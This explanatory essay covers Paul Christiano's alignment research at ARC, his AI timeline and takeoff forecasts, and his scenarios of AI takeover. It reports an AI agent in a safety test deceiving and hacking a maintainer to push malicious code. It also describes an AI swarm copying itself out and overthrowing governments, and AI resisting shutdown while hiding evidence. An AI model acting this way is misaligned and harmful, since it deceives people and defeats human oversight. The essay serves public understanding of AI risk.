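ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives an example of this reasoning. Suppose each number below about a billion counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average. In a random sample of 100, 60 count as +1. A pollster would estimate the average at 0.2. ARC's researcher would start from zero, because there is no reason to expect either kind to be more common, and would add only what the 100 checked numbers contribute to the average, which is 20 divided by about a billion. The second estimate is far better, since the two kinds are almost equally common. The rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones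 already seen, because a deceptive model could behave well in every case its developers look at.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) applied this approach to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Its algorithms track the statistics of a network's internal numbers from one layer to the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithms beat random sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their advantage was even greater for rare outputs.

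This is a real advance, but on networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so contain no learned behavior to uncover. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC opened this contest in June 2026 to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC has made some progress on trained two-layer networks, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls handling trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use and leaves it to further research.

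The goal is to watch a network during training, record the structure it acquires, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train it until the estimate is low enough. The ARC researcher says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has recently spent very little time on what behaviour to reward. Anomaly detection, the part that comes most directly from the diamond problem, is mostly on hold. The researcher could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

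### What became of the plan

ARC has not produced the algorithm Christiano described in 2021, a practical one that labs could adopt immediately. It has a clear statement of the problem, a good result on random networks, and a long list of remaining steps. In the AMA, Christiano valued other groups' abstract work on reasoning but said he would prefer research that was "more directly going for the throat". The same complaint now applies to ARC's work on random networks, although its researchers are studying problems defined well enough that they can tell when they are making progress.

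ARC influenced labs more through advice about deploying models, which Christiano had put second in his plan. Beth Barnes built an evaluations team there. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team became independent later that year and took the name METR. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano spent almost half an hour on responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to not going further until their models have specified safeguards. Labs can use such tests and policies to decide when to stop, but not to work out how to align a model.

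In September 2026 Christiano cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for joining OpenAI's board, and wrote that the AI industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. Two months later, in the interview with Patel, he still gave no single approach better than even odds. The part of the interview about alignment is titled "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it". The plan relies on AI systems to find the missing method while those systems rapidly become more powerful.

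## Forecasts: when advanced AI arrives, how fast, and how it goes wrong

In 2021 Christiano thought alignment researchers probably had decades to find a method that worked. When someone in the AMA asked for his median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, he answered 2065. He wasn't sure what the questioner meant by the term, so he gave the year for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that gets the world economy doubling every four years. His distribution was broad in both directions, with perhaps a 25% chance of TAI by 2040.

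Another of his answers implied a much earlier date. Asked how many more ideas the field needed for human-level AI, counting only ideas about as big as a better activation function (the rule by which an artificial neuron responds to its inputs), Christiano said probably none. He thought such ideas mostly multiply the effect of computing power, and that training models on tasks that demand thought would eventually be enough. His median estimate was that this would take ten more orders of magnitude of improvement, a factor of ten billion, with about half coming from hardware and half from better software. If hardware and software together improve tenfold every two years, that takes 20 years and the median is 2041. For the median to be 2065, each factor of ten has to take more than four years. Christiano thought the clash might reflect some "legitimate signal" from a different way of estimating,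 as well as haste.

He also gave a 70% chance of TAI within five years if all computers became a trillion times faster, which is 12 OOMs. He put 90% on TAI being possible with that much computing power, and 80% on people adapting their methods quickly enough to build it. The questioner objected that the 80% shouldn't count, because the exercise was meant to find out how much computing power TAI needs with existing ideas, so the relevant figure would be about 90%. The questioner said that Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model had a median of 12 OOMs, which makes the equivalent figure 50%. So doubts about what computing power could do don't explain the late date.

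### Counting in doublings

Christiano measured the speed of takeoff by how fast the world economy grows. An economy that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is 9% if it doubles in eight years, 19% if in four, 41% if in two and 100% if in one. At about 3% a year, close to the recent average, doubling takes about 23 years.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at "maybe 25%". He counted a takeoff as fast if a one-year doubling of the economy starts before a four-year doubling has finished. In a gradual takeoff, the economy might double in eight years, then in four, two and one, so people would live through 14 years of increasingly obvious upheaval before the one-year doubling began. In a fast takeoff, a one-year doubling might come straight after the eight-year one, without the six years of slower doublings in between.

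In the months before the AMA, Christiano had become more inclined to expect each doubling to take a quarter or an eighth as long as the last, instead of half. He reasoned that if solar panels, robotics and software kept improving without diminishing returns, existing trends would imply a sharper acceleration than the Industrial Revolution "even without AI weirdness". He had started to take this possibility more seriously without finding new evidence for it.

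One questioner thought that humanity could lose its last chance to change course before economic growth picked up at all. Christiano replied that he knew of no reasonable definition on which this was very likely. He put the chance that AI lets a small group take over the world before it speeds up the economy at about 10%. He put the chance that leading developers keep the technology to themselves at perhaps 5%, because a rival country that used it widely would outgrow them unless their lead was very large. Another commenter pointed out that this assumes money buys progress. If the best researchers are committed to their projects and nobody will sell chips, a richer rival can't catch up, and a developer who releases a system may teach competitors how it works.

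The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long been the central figures in arguments about takeoff. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between them in 2011, according to a sponsor's note to Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026). Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could pull far ahead of everyone else, an event nicknamed "FOOM". His critics compared this to a blacksmith walking into the town square and making everyone bow before his mighty industry, an image Christiano enjoyed. Christiano mostly sided with Hanson, because he considered earlier technical change a good guide and found Yudkowsky's arguments about AI in particular fairly weak. But he also thought Hanson relied too much on a short, noisy record of past economic transitions, and called the justification for Hanson's dates "almost comically flimsy".

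Christiano would rather have seen Hanson debate Carl Shulman, whose views were closer to his own. He predicted that Hanson would ask whether Shulman's scenario counted as a FOOM, and that Shulman would answer that it was fast enough to upend geopolitics. They could then more or less agree and end the debate there.

### A disaster in plain view

In August 2019 Christiano had estimated that failures of alignment made the future about 10% worse in expectation. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his reasons for not going higher, which he called "saving throws". There might be no serious problem, people might cope with it if they try, theorists might solve it in advance, or developers might refuse to build something that would destroy what they value. If the chance of a serious problem is two in three, as he guessed, and each of the other three saving throws fails half the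 time, all four fail in about 8% of cases. He warned that they were not independent, because an incompetent civilisation is more likely to fail at several of them.

COVID-19 gave Christiano some evidence about how competently people respond to a crisis. He had thought there was a moderate chance that they would show exceptional ability when a problem was doing enormous economic damage and had everyone's attention, but he found the response "par for the course". Someone asked why nobody had sped up the vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Christiano thought such trials alone might have saved weeks or months, and that adding other human trials and some extra money could have saved 6 to 12 months. He speculated that doctors took the rules protecting volunteers seriously, that experimenters had little to gain, and that manufacturers didn't want to be associated with a trial that ended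 up looking bad.

After the pandemic, Christiano put more weight on AI disasters that happen slowly while people protest loudly and achieve little. He also raised his overall estimate of the probability of doom, though he hadn't worked out by how much.

When another questioner asked him to assume that AI had caused human extinction and explain why, he described a disaster of this kind, with no dramatic moment when the machines seized control. He started from a story he had already published, in which people fix every problem that watchdogs can explain and only incomprehensible ones remain. He expected reality to be worse. Developers would not follow best practice, and their systems' long-term predictions would miss the risk of collapse. Watchdogs would have good arguments, but the remaining problems would be "not quite obvious enough that institutions can respond intelligently to them".

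### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled fairly soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the world's best school students work on six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

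Christiano treated the forecasts as a contest for credibility. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he gave that outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If none did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of 1.1. Christiano also committed to raising his chance of TAI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, if there was a clear win.

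In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true.

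Yudkowsky clearly won on gold, but it is less clear how much the result tells us about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had said in advance that gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problem, would change his views less. He had also warned that the forecast was mostly a "brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought most deep learning researchers would have given a probability even higher than 16%. That had made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

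### From decades to months

Christiano had already shortened his timelines by the time of the Olympiad result. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure for capturing a star's energy. He took this to mean about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He said the figures were six to nine months old and that he might say 60% by 2040 if he reasoned it through again, but he didn't know which estimate he would endorse after more thought.

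For the 2030 forecast, he reasoned that AI would need to be doing human jobs within about three or four years. He gave a model only a 50% chance of being smart enough, even with five orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4 and better software. He then roughly halved that to allow for gathering data and reorganising jobs around the model. He also thought training a model to work well over a whole month might cost far more than training it to predict the next word, because month-long tasks provide so few training examples.

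In his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year and a 15% chance within three. He gave the numbers to convey the size of the problem and did not claim that they came from a precise model.

His main worry was that AI would soon take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, while his own guess ranged from several months to several years. Better AI would then provide more and better researchers, who would improve AI further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose one doubling of software quality takes four months and doubles the researchers' output. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes three months and the third just over two. If that pattern continued, the number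 of doublings would grow without limit before the sixteenth month, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed progress. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes six months and the third nine, so progress slows down.

Christiano found the evidence very uncertain, but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence and that, without more robust alignment, humanity would permanently lose control of it.

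Two months later he gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, three evening talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little success as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, and called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". A few days later, in the November interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow.

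### Different events, different conditions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists different meanings of "timelines", including the time until a capability arrives, until it affects the physical world, until a visible takeover and until everyone's death. Christiano's estimates cover several of these, and some of the estimates apply only if nobody slows down.

| Date | What he was estimating | Estimate |
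|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost to misalignment | About 10% |
| April–May 2021 | TAI by 2040 | About 25% |
| October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2040 | 40%, perhaps 60% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year, all things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years, all things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
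| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if development does not slow | About one in three |
| November 2026 | Takeover within three years, at the fastest possible pace | About 50% |

The forecasts did move towards earlier dates. AI that could build a Dyson sphere is much harder to achieve than AI that doubles the economy in four years, yet in 2023 Christiano gave it a higher probability by the same year. Spread evenly, his 25% for TAI by 2040 is about 1.5% a year, whereas the November 2026 estimate is a one-in-three chance of something more powerful in a single year. The condition that development does not slow explains some of this difference, but surely not most of it.

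It is harder to tell whether his estimate of the one-year risk rose between September and November. "Nearer 10% than 1%" could describe 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio. The coin flip doesn't show a rise from September's 15% either, because it assumes the fastest possible development, while the 15% allows for people slowing development down.

The 2019 figure also can't be compared directly with the later ones, because it measured lost value. Christiano thought then that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", so his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover may have been well above 10%. He also said that more value would be lost if AI came soon, so shorter timelines would have raised his estimate of the loss even if he had learned nothing new about alignment.

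But he had seen new evidence since 2019, when he told AI Impacts that he would take notice if an AI behaved nicely so that it could betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it. In the September statement, he wrote that recent incidents had shown that AI trained to maximise reward might really undermine human control and hide the evidence. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, recounts an example from his Toronto lectures. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. To get past the software's human maintainer, the agent created a fake user to support its request and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent lied to complete a task, which is less frightening than a long-planned betrayal, but it still deceived people who stood in its way.

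Christiano's picture of the disaster has also changed. His best guess in 2021 didn't include a dramatic seizure of power, but his 2026 scenario does. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government, possibly within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the scenario remarkably close, apart from the timing, to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

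Weak institutions play a part in both stories. In Toronto, Christiano said that an AI resisting a shutdown could spread confusion, leaving people unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or the tech companies. AI might also go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave very little time for the protests and hearings in his earlier story. He therefore wanted developers to stop training bigger, smarter models until they had a reliable way to slow down later (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

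Gradualists can point out that AI has advanced largely by training known kinds of network on a larger scale, in several companies at once. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five Olympiad problems, and no single developer has yet leapt far ahead of the others. The economic effects have also lagged behind the technical progress. Part of Christiano's November interview is about why AI revenue growth is slowing when METR says AI progress has doubled.

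The same lag is awkward for the gradualists, because Christiano's 2021 definition of a slow takeoff required the economy to speed up first. In the discussion of the Olympiad forecasts, Yudkowsky said he thought the world economy was less likely to double in four years before the end of the world than Christiano did. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but noted that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win before 2045 unless the world ended. The world economy has not yet doubled even in eight years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will come before a four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky will have been right about the order. Christiano had already lost some faith in economic warning signs by 2023, when he told Patel that a usable trend in AI's economic value might appear only a year or two before "the end of days".

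Fast-takeoff theorists can also cite signs that the research loop has begun. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites findings from METR's three months inside Anthropic as part of its case for a rapid acceleration. But faster research doesn't prove that the loop will keep gaining speed, and informed people still disagree about whether it will. In a November 2026 discussion, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).
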